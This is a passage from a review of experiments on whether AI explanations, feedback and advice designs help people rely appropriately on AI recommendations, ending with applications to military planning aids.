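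In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) report two online experiments with 1,511 people. Participants estimated how likely couples who had met at a speed-dating event were to want a second date, then saw the AI's estimate and could revise their own. Some received no explanation, some saw which facts mattered most to the model in general, and others saw which mattered most for the couple they were judging. In half of the conditions, participants also learned the outcome after each case.

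The researchers measured how far people moved towards the AI's estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

Someone who starts at 40 per cent, sees an AI estimate of 70 and settles on 55 has given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. A weight above 1 means the person went past the AI's estimate, and a negative weight means they moved away from it.

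Neither type of explanation reliably increased the weight people gave the advice. Outcome feedback had a larger and more consistent effect, but both feedback and explanations improved accuracy only modestly. With feedback, some people overshot the AI's estimate and others moved away from it. After following advice that turned out worse than their own first estimate, people tended to trust the AI less in later cases and often went against it.

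Only ten cases counted towards the results, so participants had little chance to learn. A surprising outcome for one couple is almost no evidence of how reliable the AI is. Ahn and colleagues show that feedback changes how people use advice, but seeing a few outcomes does not seem enough to teach them when to follow it.

### Explanations from language models

More recent experiments have used explanations written by language models. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. Each participant saw eight answers from a fictional model called Theta, four of them wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to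 sources, both or neither. The researchers produced the explanations by telling ChatGPT that an answer was correct, even when it was wrong, and asking why.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right (%) | Agreed when Theta was wrong (%) | Participants' overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 | 44.5 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | 47.7 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 52.6 |
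| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 | 51.5 |

Explanations made participants more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers, whether or not the answers came with sources. Sources without an explanation increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Participants who saw neither explanations nor sources agreed more often with wrong answers than right ones, probably because the wrong answers to these questions sounded more plausible.

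The overall accuracy figures depend on Theta being right half the time. If people kept agreeing at the same rates, explanations alone would produce more correct answers than sources alone once Theta was right more than about 75 per cent of the time, because there would be fewer wrong answers for people to catch using the sources. Which of the two features ranks higher can therefore depend on how often the researchers make the AI err.

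Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37 per cent of the time if they opened a source and 24 per cent if they didn't. They also took about twice as long on questions where they opened one. Since people chose whether to click, part of the difference in accuracy may reflect how careful they already were. They opened sources slightly less often when there was also an explanation (25 against 28 per cent). That difference could be chance, but people might also have treated the explanation as a substitute for checking.

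Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its figures of about 213 million people in Brazil and 430 million on the continent put the share at about half. People accepted the wrong answer 70 per cent of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83 per cent when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, so differences between the questions may account for some of this gap.

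### Advice on car prices

Kim and colleagues asked questions that most people could not answer. The car-price experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* used a more familiar task and a more accurate AI. In it, 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars judged whether the prices in German listings were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 advised them and was right on 75 per cent of the cars. Half of the participants also saw its written reasons.

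People followed correct advice 74.6 per cent of the time with explanations and 69.9 per cent without. They overruled wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference well within chance. Over 100 cars, people with explanations would make about four more correct decisions where the AI was right and about half a decision fewer where it was wrong. Anyone who followed all the advice would have scored 75 per cent, but the best experimental group averaged 67 per cent. The explanations therefore raised accuracy by getting people to agree more often with an AI they had been overruling too much, and there is no sign that they helped people find its mistakes.

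Some participants also saw the AI's separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical details. The researchers had chosen the listings so that the advice was right equally often whether or not these verdicts agreed. People nonetheless followed the advice more when they could see that the verdicts agreed. Overall, showing the two verdicts increased how often people followed correct advice, from 69.8 to 74.7 per cent, but reduced how often they overruled wrong advice, from 41.9 to 35.8 per cent.

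In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) used a much less accurate AI, altering some of its input data so that it was wrong half the time. Their 200 participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. About half of the participants also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. Across both groups, participants abandoned an average of about one correct first judgment over the 12 cars and corrected 0.6 wrong ones, so the advice made their judgments less accurate overall.

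Participants who saw explanations rated the AI as more transparent. Those who rated it as more transparent also tended to consider it more competent and to hold it more responsible for the result, and both views were associated with switching to wrong answers more often. But among people with similar views on competence and responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent switched to wrong answers less often. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations help people examine the advice but also make them more willing to defer to it.

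This is plausible, but the experiment is only weak evidence for it. The researchers randomly assigned explanations but not attitudes. The correlation between seeing explanations and switching to wrong answers was only 0.105, which could easily arise by chance among 200 people. Participants also filled in the questionnaire after judging all the cars, so some may have rated the AI as competent because they had already followed it.

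### Explanations that cite evidence

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed a more demanding setting, two trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, then saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of its two AI teammates before giving its final answer. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong and answered "carbon" with 93 per cent confidence. The other correctly answered "nitrogen" with 87 per cent confidence, which the team had already chosen and kept. Anyone who knows that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 can check that the answer is element 7.

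Teams' first answers were right 43 per cent of the time and their final answers 82 per cent. A randomly chosen AI teammate would have been right 59 per cent of the time. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12 per cent more often when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question, but AI agents that cited clues may also have been better in other ways. Every AI answer came with an explanation, so the tournaments can't show how teams would have done without explanations.

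The best predictors of a correct AI answer included how well its explanation showed an understanding of the question and how coherent its reasoning was, as rated by a language model, but players' choices depended more on surface features, such as whether an explanation contained quotations. Only grounding in evidence was among the six strongest predictors of both correctness and players' choices. When teams revised their answers, the researchers attributed the change to an explanation in only 4 per cent of cases and to agreement between the AIs in 55 per cent.

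### Testing the cost-benefit account

If effort explains the mixed results, explanations should reduce over-reliance where they make checking much easier than solving, and make little difference elsewhere.

| Task and explanation | Is checking much easier than solving? | Following of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews, highlighted words | No | Rose |
| Book reviews, highlighted words | No | Fell |
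| Logic questions, short argument | No | Rose |
| Large mazes, highlighted path | Yes | Fell |
| Large mazes, list of moves | Only slightly | No detectable change |
| Factual questions, written explanation | No, unless it contradicts itself | Rose |
| Factual questions, links to sources | Yes, for those who open them | Fell |
| Car prices, written reasons | No | No detectable change |

The account correctly predicts where over-reliance decreased, except for the book reviews. But this classification, like Fok and Weld's, relies on judgments made after the results were known. The maze studies are stronger evidence because Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the difficulty themselves and registered most of their predictions in advance.

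Explanations sometimes increased over-reliance, probably partly because some people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the answer is sound. The effort of checking does not account for the increase by itself, since people who found an explanation too much trouble to check would ignore it and follow wrong advice as often as before. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 28 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, and one complained that such answers "felt incomplete". The list of moves through the maze did not increase over-reliance, perhaps because a string of directions doesn't sound like an argument.

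An explanation can therefore make an answer both easier to check and more persuasive, and whether it reduces or increases over-reliance depends on which effect is stronger. For a planning aid, a map showing the proposed route and the bridge's load limit would probably help more than a fluent paragraph about why the route is sensible, because the officer can compare the limit with the weight of the trucks in a few seconds.

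### Limits of short online tasks

Many participants in online experiments barely read the explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to predict whether students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong option in one explanation, and 87 per cent of the people who saw that explanation missed the instruction. In 45 per cent of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion before making their final choice.

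Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5 per cent before the AI's suggestion to 72.3 per cent after it, close to the AI's own 73 per cent, so they were not simply clicking at random. Those who took longer did no better. Everyone who saw the hidden instruction had already chosen the same answer as the AI, so they had little reason to read on. Across the experiment, people took about half as long to make the second decision when the AI agreed with them. So when an experiment finds no benefit from explanations, the explanations may have contained nothing useful, or few people may have read them.

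Short experiments also give people little time to learn an AI's weaknesses. In Gor and colleagues' tournaments, the rate at which teams chose the right answer when their AI teammates disagreed rose from 27 to 75 per cent over successive rounds. A single session of 12 cars without feedback would not show any such improvement. It also would not show whether people stop checking an AI's advice after months of good advice.

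The researchers also decide how often the AI is wrong and, in several experiments, what its mistakes look like. The simulated AI's errors in the mazes were always visible because they crossed a wall, and Matschak and colleagues designed errors that people could identify. A planning aid, by contrast, might make a serious mistake once in 200 recommendations, and of a kind nobody anticipated. People who have just seen an AI fail on half of the cars may be much more alert than an officer who has never seen the aid fail.

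Finally, most participants were lay people with little at stake beyond a small payment. An officer who knows bridges could spot an impossible load limit that a lay person would accept. The officer would also be held responsible for losing a convoy. But knowledge can also make people too confident in their own answers. In the trivia tournaments, some of the strongest teams were among those most likely to reject the AI's correct advice.

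## Experiments that change how advice is presented

People often accept an explained recommendation without examining the explanation, so several research teams have changed how the advice is presented. Some make users think before they see the AI's answer, and some add arguments against that answer. Others show evidence without any answer, or help with the work that comes before a decision. A successful design has to reduce over-reliance without making people reject more correct advice.

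### Thinking before seeing the advice

Doctors use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis to interrupt snap judgments, and researchers call these devices "cognitive forcing functions". *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied them to AI advice. Its 199 participants were shown photographs of meals and asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. In a quarter of the photographs, a simulated AI missed the highest-carbohydrate ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

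Some participants worked without AI. Others immediately saw the AI's suggestion, along with each substitute's carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity. In the three forcing designs, participants saw the same information only after they asked for it, made a first choice or waited 30 seconds.

| Found the right ingredient to remove (%) | All meals | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42 | 49 | 40 |
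| Explained advice shown immediately | 56 | 8 | 72 |
| Forcing designs | 57 | 27 | 67 |

The last column is estimated from the other two. Forcing reduced the share of people who followed a wrong suggestion from 64 to 48 per cent, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The estimates suggest people lost about as much accuracy by rejecting right advice as they gained by rejecting wrong advice. On the meals the AI got wrong, people without it still did far better than those who thought first and then saw its suggestion.

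Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. Those who most liked and trusted their version tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that designs that reduce over-reliance are less popular, although average ratings for trust and preference did not differ detectably between forcing and immediate advice. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more from forcing, but only on the harder measure, which also required choosing the best substitute.

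Spillner and colleagues tested the first-choice design separately in their experiment on predicting which students would graduate. About half of the participants judged each student before seeing the AI's prediction, and the others saw it immediately. Deciding first increased over-reliance, making the odds of accepting a wrong prediction about 1.6 times as high, whether or not the AI gave explanations. Participants who decided first also took about two and a half minutes longer to finish the study.

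Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's view. The tasks also differed in what people could learn by studying a case first. Someone who studies a photograph of a meal can notice potatoes that the AI will miss, but studying a student's grades for longer may not reveal that the student will drop out. However, the AI was wrong about only four of the 15 students, so the result may depend partly on those four.

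Another approach leaves out part of the explanation so that people have to think about the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. If an explanation helps people check an answer, withholding part of it seems a mistake.

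In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) tried prompting users to reflect in an experiment on meal planning for people with diabetes. In one design, the AI asked users questions about its suggestion. In another, users rated their own confidence. Neither detectably improved accuracy, but showing the AI's confidence alongside the user's did. Each design had only 18 participants, too few to detect a modest effect.

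### Arguing against the advice

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason adapted the advice to how much the user trusted the AI at that moment. Lay people answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed simulated patients. In each of their 30 cases, participants decided alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, decided again, learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI out of ten.

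The doctors' trust affected whether they then accepted the AI's diagnoses. They accepted 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 per cent otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason therefore added a short argument for the AI's answer when trust was below five. When trust was above eight, they added a counter-explanation with one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. They measured inappropriate reliance by adding the share of wrong advice people followed to the share of right advice they rejected.

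| Change compared with no added text | Supporting explanation, low trust | Counter-explanation, high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance | 13–31% lower | – |
| Over-reliance | – | 10–23% lower |
| Total inappropriate reliance | 9–38% lower | 19–36% lower |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 10–19% higher | 8–20% higher |

The ranges cover lay people with a well-calibrated AI, lay people with an overconfident one, and doctors. Total inappropriate reliance fell along with over-reliance, so people who saw counter-explanations were not simply rejecting more advice. But the largest gains, 38 per cent less inappropriate reliance and 20 per cent better accuracy, each come from a single setting and apply only when the person's trust was low or high and they had first disagreed with the AI. The gains across all disagreements were smaller.

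Showing the explanations every time worked less well. Always showing supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. Among lay people with high trust in the overconfident AI, those who always saw counter-explanations did worse than those who saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people examine counter-arguments less closely when they see them every time. A planning aid that attached the same warning about bridges to every route would probably have this problem.

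A ten-second pause before the final decision also reduced over-reliance among lay people with high trust, so counter-explanations may work partly by slowing people down. A ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not help people with low trust.

The results with doctors are encouraging, but there were only 20 in each group. They worked online for small payments, and no patient's health was at stake. The method also requires a measure of the user's trust, for which the experiments used participants' own ratings. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the AI's recent accuracy and similar signs, they often missed moments of low or high trust. Participants also learned the correct answer after each case, which is seldom possible outside an experiment.

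A more basic objection is that the system chooses its arguments based on the user's attitude, not on whether the advice is likely to be right. If it presents arguments for its recommendation whenever an officer has doubts, it will do so even when the officer has good reason to doubt. Srinivasan and Thomason themselves warn that designers could use a model of a person's trust to manipulate that person.

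### Giving evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support*, Miller (2023) objects that cognitive forcing only delays the recommendation and that the system still explains only its own choice. Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which lets users choose which options to examine and shows them evidence for and against each. In one example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possibilities to three. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's colour and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it.

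A study of trainee anaesthetists provides part of the case for this design. The trainees who did best settled on a diagnosis early and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did little better. An officer could use an evaluative aid similarly, choosing route A and then asking what counts against it.

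Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that calculates how strongly each fact supports an option. For a hypothesis h and a fact x,

weight of evidence = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ].

Suppose heavy rain preceded 60 per cent of the days when a road was blocked and 20 per cent of the days when it was open. Heavy rain is then three times as likely before a blocked day as before an open one, so its weight in favour of "blocked" is log 3, or about 1.1. A fact that is equally common in both cases has a weight of zero, and one that is more common before open days has a negative weight. The system adds up the weights, which assumes that the facts are independent, so it would treat two reports from the same patrol as separate evidence.

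Participants judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price, using six facts about each house. The first group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it, the second saw the same evidence without the prediction, and the third saw the evidence for all three prices. The third group made more accurate decisions than the others. It also relied less on wrong predictions than the first group, but rejected slightly more of the right ones.

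Participants could still work out the hidden prediction by adding up the evidence. The researchers had made the three price classes equally common in the data, so the AI always predicted the price with the greatest total weight of evidence. The benefit may therefore have come more from seeing the case for the other prices than from the absence of a recommendation.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. Participants estimated the chance that each of four people earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts about them. They worked alone or were given a recommendation, evidence, both, or evidence that appeared only when they clicked a button. The last version, which is closest to Miller's proposal, did not significantly improve decisions, and participants engaged only superficially with the evidence.

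The effort required may explain the difference. Le and colleagues showed some evidence by default and used six facts per house, while Kornowicz made people request evidence drawn from 20 facts. Miller had already conceded that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too, and that weighing several options would probably take more mental effort than considering one recommendation. In a survey at a talk, all but three of more than 100 people had preferred an adviser who gives feedback on their ideas to one who announces an answer, but people who like this kind of help in principle may still not use it.

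People read more of the evidence when it is easy to access. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. Everyone saw the verdict and the AI's certainty, and could open two documents in the same window. Two-thirds also received a written explanation of either the verdict or the AI's uncertainty. The experiment therefore shows what explanations add to evidence, but not the effect of withholding a verdict.

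Sixty-four per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas people in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where the sources were links to other pages, opened a link only about a quarter of the time. Explanations partly replaced reading the documents. Participants without explanations opened all the documents 83 per cent of the time, compared with 55 to 57 per cent for those with explanations. But explanations made no detectable difference to reliance. Overall, participants used the AI's verdict 73 per cent of the time when it was right and 36 per cent when it was wrong.

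Participants who didn't want to use the verdict could choose "do more research" without penalty. An officer who has to move the convoy before dark can't put off the decision so easily. In trial sessions without a time limit, people had often read the documents and ignored the AI, so Warren and colleagues changed the question and allowed five minutes per claim. The documents also did not name their sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign of reliability. A planning aid should therefore show who made a report and when, as well as what it contains.

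### Helping before the decision

An aid can also do most of its work before anyone has to decide. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested this with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots had to choose another airport after an engine failure, after a passenger's suspected heart attack and after their destination closed. All of them had a table of nearby airports with weather, runway and fuel information, and the researchers gave each pilot one of four versions:

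- the table alone, available once the emergency began;
- the table with up to three recommended airports, also available only then;
- continuous support, which highlighted possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight but recommended none;
- continuous support during normal flight, followed by recommendations in the emergency.

The most revealing test was the closure of Hamburg airport. The system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but did not account for other diverted flights filling it. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI considered only what was in the table. Even so, six of the eight pilots who had only recommendations chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with one of the eight who had the table alone. Four pilots with continuous support did the same, as did three with both continuous support and recommendations.

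Only the difference between recommendations and the table alone was statistically significant, and with eight pilots per group the other comparisons are very uncertain. Continuous support also biased some pilots. The system marked slightly wet runways in red, and these pilots became warier of Berlin even though they considered its runway safe.

Pilots did not decide faster with recommendations than with continuous support. After the engine failure, they decided 85 to 119 seconds faster on average with every AI version than with the table alone. In the medical emergency, pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds faster than those with only recommendations, though the difference was of borderline significance (p = .073). Many of the pilots with both had already settled on Casablanca in case something urgent happened, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. Pilots without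 such a plan had to check the recommendation first.

Advance preparation helped less when the situation changed. Dealing with the engine failure took several minutes, and by then the aircraft had moved and the pilots' earlier plans were out of date. When Hamburg closed, most pilots had prepared for an urgent landing, but they needed a convenient airport near their destination.

Thirty of the 32 pilots said the main benefit was seeing so much information quickly. Seventeen found recommendations helpful or wanted them, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. Everyone accepted the highlights. When pilots asked how the system worked, they most often asked what its figures included, such as whether the time to an airport allowed for the approach. Several suggested showing recommendations only after pilots had reached their own decision. One compared this to a captain who keeps quiet about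 a preferred airport so that the first officer will give an independent opinion.

### Which designs suit a staff with a deadline

None of these experiments involved a military staff, and how much time a design adds depends on the decision. Spillner and colleagues' participants took about ten extra seconds per student to make a first judgment. An officer choosing between two roads might need a minute, which is acceptable even with five minutes left. A staff that had to develop its own full course of action before seeing the aid's would be doing the work that the aid was supposed to save. It could instead write down its preferred option and main worry, but none of these experiments tested that. Deciding first reduced over-reliance in one experiment and increased it in another, so a long delay for it is hard to justify.

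A ten-second pause or a two-line counter-argument would fit almost any deadline. It is harder to know when to use them, because counter-arguments worked best when they appeared selectively. Staff officers would find it a nuisance to rate their trust after each recommendation, and most would stop answering. An aid might instead add a counter-argument when its confidence is low or the conditions are unfamiliar. That seems a better trigger than the officer's trust, because it depends on how likely the advice is to be wrong, but it would need its own test.

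Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions where people have time to explore the options, so it suits a planning staff with a day to compare three courses of action better than an officer with five minutes. The staff would need to see the evidence for all three in one window, because people under pressure may not request it.

For urgent decisions, continuous support is the most promising design, although the evidence comes from only 32 pilots. It lets people do much of the reading and comparison in the hours before the deadline. If the aid has been flagging changes on both roads since morning, the officer already knows about the weak bridge on road B when the order to move arrives, and needs to check only what has changed since. The aid can then show its recommendation as a check on the officer's choice. This preparation is much less useful when the situation changes suddenly,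 as it often does in war.

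## Experiments on planning and command tasks

A plan is harder to judge than a single answer because it has many steps and may fail at one that looked sound when the staff approved it. Researchers who study explanations of plans have measured whether people understand what the AI will do, whether they trust it, whether they follow its good advice and reject its bad advice, and whether the mission turns out better. A gain on one measure doesn't guarantee a gain on another. For example, an officer may learn that an AI that plans convoy routes chooses paved roads whenever it can, and so predict its choices correctly, but still approve a route along a paved road that the enemy has mined.

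### Predicting the AI's next move

Madumal and colleagues tested their causal explanations on 120 people recruited online, in four groups of 30. Participants watched five 15-second clips of the StarCraft II agent. Three of the groups could also ask why the agent had taken one action or not taken another. In reply, one group read the short causal explanations, which link an action to the agent's goal, one read a more detailed version, and one read only that the action was likely to increase some relevant variable.

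Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, so the maximum was 16 and always answering "I don't know" would have scored 8. The averages were 10.9 with short causal explanations, 10.2 with detailed ones, 9.0 with relevant variables and 8.5 with no explanation. Only people given short causal explanations scored reliably higher than those given none (p = .006). Counting "I don't know" as wrong barely changed the scores, so few people can have used it. People with short causal explanations therefore predicted about 5.5 of the eight actions correctly, compared with about 4.2 for people without explanations.

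Four of the eight clips showed new behaviour that participants could work out only by combining causal chains from different clips, and they did slightly worse on these. The researchers excluded anyone who spent only a few seconds on the explanations and tasks or wrote gibberish answers, so the result applies to people who make an effort, which many users of explanations don't. In a follow-up by the same team, with 90 people and three scenarios, including search and rescue, causal explanations also did better than two alternatives.

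Causal explanations did not significantly change how confident people were in the agent or how reliable, predictable or safe they thought it was. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more time with the agent, or that it "is simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If the agent plays poorly, an explanation that raised people's trust in it would be harmful.

More explanation can also make people worse at predicting what an AI will do. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) gave some participants two kinds of explanation of a game-playing agent at once. These participants needed much more mental effort, and in some situations they were worse than every other group at predicting the agent's next action.

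### Trust in a brittle agent

Rising trust is especially hard to interpret when the AI is unreliable. Druce, Harradon and Tittle tested their Amidar display on 18 people, using agents of a kind that scored well on familiar boards but played badly when a small detail changed. One group saw the display, and the other saw only the game. After watching three agents in 36 clips, participants rated their trust and acceptance on five-point scales.

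Trust averaged 3.32 with the display and 2.60 without it. The abstract reports a statistically significant increase, but the results section reports that the difference was not significant (p = .058). That p-value matches the reported test statistic only if the test was one-sided. A two-sided test would give about .12. Acceptance rose significantly, from 2.67 to 4.02 (p = .03).

The acceptance questions were about whether the *interface* helped people understand how the agent would perform in different conditions. A screen showing only the game would score badly on these questions, whatever people thought of the agent. The trust questionnaire combined a statement that the participant could tell when to trust the agent with a statement that the agent played well. A good explanation of a brittle agent should raise agreement with the first statement and lower agreement with the second, so an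 average of the two cannot show whether the explanation had these effects.

Participants also looked at 36 still frames and predicted how well each agent would do. This was the best test of whether they had learned when to trust an agent, and the group with the display scored only slightly higher. That group had also received about 15 minutes of training, while the other had received less than five, so the extra attention may partly explain even the higher ratings. The same developers found a similar pattern when 22 people used a system that classified images of pedestrians and came with explanations. Trust and acceptance improved, but people's predictions of the system's output did not.

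### When a full explanation does worse than none

Winikoff compared full explanations, contrastive explanations and no explanation in an online survey. Participants read six short scenarios, three about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 responses, after excluding 30 people who failed an attention check and 27 whose answers to two sets of trust questions disagreed too much.

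Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, the median ratings were 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot (p = .009) and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone (p = .042). Neither kind differed significantly from no explanation, which fell between them. In two scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who got no explanation (p = .010 and .012). Neither result would remain significant after correcting for the six scenarios tested, so the finding needs to be replicated.

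These were the pancake-flipping and charging-station scenarios, in which people who saw both explanations side by side preferred the full one. People can therefore prefer an explanation that lowers their confidence in the system. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put readers off. A list of six reasons may also give readers more to disagree with. That disagreement is a drawback if the action is right, but it could be what a commander needs if the action is wrong. The survey can't distinguish these cases, because Winikoff treats both systems as trustworthy and participants never had to decide whether to follow them.

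### Catching a planner's mistakes

In *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, Das, Kim and Chernova (2022) had 105 participants, in seven groups of 15, make decisions while running a restaurant kitchen in a computer game. The participants had to deliver several meals on time, and a planning program recommended each next action. For three of the groups, about 15 per cent of the recommendations were bad. All participants knew that recommendations could be bad.

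To create a bad recommendation, the researchers replaced the best action with one needed for a later meal. The result looked sensible but delayed the meal that was due. The program presented its advice in one of three forms:

- **Recommendation only:** "Chop the tomato."
- **Causal links:** "Chop the tomato for the salad meal or pasta meal or veggie burger meal."
- **Subgoal:** "Chop the tomato for the salad meal."

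All three groups followed most of the good recommendations. The group with subgoal explanations avoided more of the bad ones, and the difference was significant in one of the two games. Causal links did not help. They listed every later step that the action made possible, so people had to guess which meal the planner was working toward.

Appropriate reliance requires this, but it probably depended on the type of mistake. The planner erred by working on the wrong meal, and the explanation named the meal, so a player who knew that the pasta was due first could see the problem at once. The convoy aid could expose a similar mistake by adding "to supply the northern depot" when the southern depot is about to run out of fuel, but that phrase would not reveal a weak bridge.

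Participants then played a last game without recommendations. Those who had seen subgoal explanations, even from the unreliable planner, delivered meals with less delay than those who had received the unreliable planner's recommendations without explanations. The explanations had apparently taught them something about organising the work, which matters to a staff that may lose its planning aid during an operation. However, each group had only 15 novices, so the evidence is limited.

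Experiments with simulated military tasks also found that explanations sometimes help, though more detail is not always better. Ning Wang and David Pynadath had people search buildings in a foreign town with a robot that scouted each one for danger. The person then decided whether to spend time putting on protective gear before going in. Automatically generated explanations of the robot's assessments improved trust and the team's performance. In a study by Julia Wright and colleagues, people guided a three-vehicle convoy while a route-planning agent suggested changes, about a third of them wrong. Participants who saw the agent's reasoning accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw none, but adding still more information about the reasoning cancelled the benefit.

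Knowing that an aid is unreliable does not by itself help people find its errors. In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman had participants check an aid's allocation of delivery trucks, a stand-in for military route planning. The aid's accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 per cent across scenarios. Participants rightly trusted the aid less when it was less accurate. But they were worse at checking its allocations when it was imperfect, possibly because its wrong answers had anchored their own. Participants who reported more experience with route planning and AI checked less accurately.

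In Lee and See's terms, these participants' trust had resolution but lacked specificity. Their trust tracked the aid's overall accuracy but didn't help them identify which trucks to recheck. Frame and colleagues also gave people a written description of how the aid worked, a flowchart, annotated tables or no explanation. Participants understood, trusted and liked the simple written description most. All three explanations described the aid's general method, so none could show where a particular allocation had gone wrong.

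### Learning when to hand over control

The CAMEL experiment came closer to a command decision. Players defended a base in StarCraft II with two squads of marines, and could command both or hand one to an AI. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues deliberately gave the AI faults that made it fail in about a third of the attacks, so players had a strong reason to find out when to use it.

Players received explanations between games rather than during them. They reviewed a recording and could click on any of the AI's actions to see what would have changed that action. An experimenter guided them through the display, had them read explanations aloud and asked what each one meant. The researchers report that players then made better choices about when to use the AI and scored higher. Some also changed the battle to suit the AI. They knew it failed when an enemy was in the bottom left quarter and the number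 of marines was odd, so they used their own squad to lure enemies out of that quarter.

This is what one would hope for from an officer who has learned that the convoy aid fails after heavy rain. The officer can ignore the aid on wet days, or send someone to measure the river to make up for the aid's missing flood data.

The result is hard to assess because Druce, Niehaus and colleagues report neither the number of participants nor a statistical test, and refer to full findings presented elsewhere. Charles River Analytics' *From Tools to Trusted Teammates*, the developer's own account, also says players scored higher but gives no figures.

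The order of the sessions is another problem. Everyone played first without the AI, then with it, and then with it again after the explanations, so by the last session they had practised more and seen more of the AI's failures. Suppose the average score rose from 155 before the explanations to 180 after them. If a comparison group that spent the same time watching recordings without explanations improved from 155 to 172, the explanations would account for only 8 of the 25 points gained.

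The researchers reply in part that they found no significant improvement between the first two sessions, when players had practice but no explanations. However, the second session also introduced an unfamiliar partner that failed a third of the time, which could have hidden any gains from practice. The training also included contrasting examples of the AI playing well and badly, which could have taught players a good deal even without the causal statements. Separating the effect of the examples from that of the causal statements would require a comparison group that saw the same examples without the statements.

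The experiment is most informative about how people resist explanations. The players had 50 to 100 hours of experience with the game and expected the AI to behave like the commercial ones they knew. Some saw a few failures, decided the AI was terrible and were reluctant to use it again. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because they thought no human would fail that way, so faithful explanations of strange faults may be the hardest for users to believe. Many talked about the AI as if it were human, saying, for example, that it was "scared of the big enemies". Some attributed elaborate goals and tactics to even simple behaviour, such as attacking the nearest enemy.

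An earlier version of the experiment failed because the game and the AI were too complicated to explain to a non-expert in about an hour. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues conclude that a simpler AI may make a better teammate than a more capable one that people can't predict.

### A language-model assistant under pressure

*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which the simulation company CAE and the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory tested a more realistic kind of aid. Ten CAE employees with no military experience protected a secure site using a drone, a patrol boat, a guard, an armed unit and emergency services. One language model wrote an overall plan using US Army manuals, and another used the plan to suggest the next step as events unfolded. A third answered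 questions and gave reasons on request.

Each person did an easy session of five threats, one after another, and a busy session of 14 threats that could overlap, each with and without the assistant.

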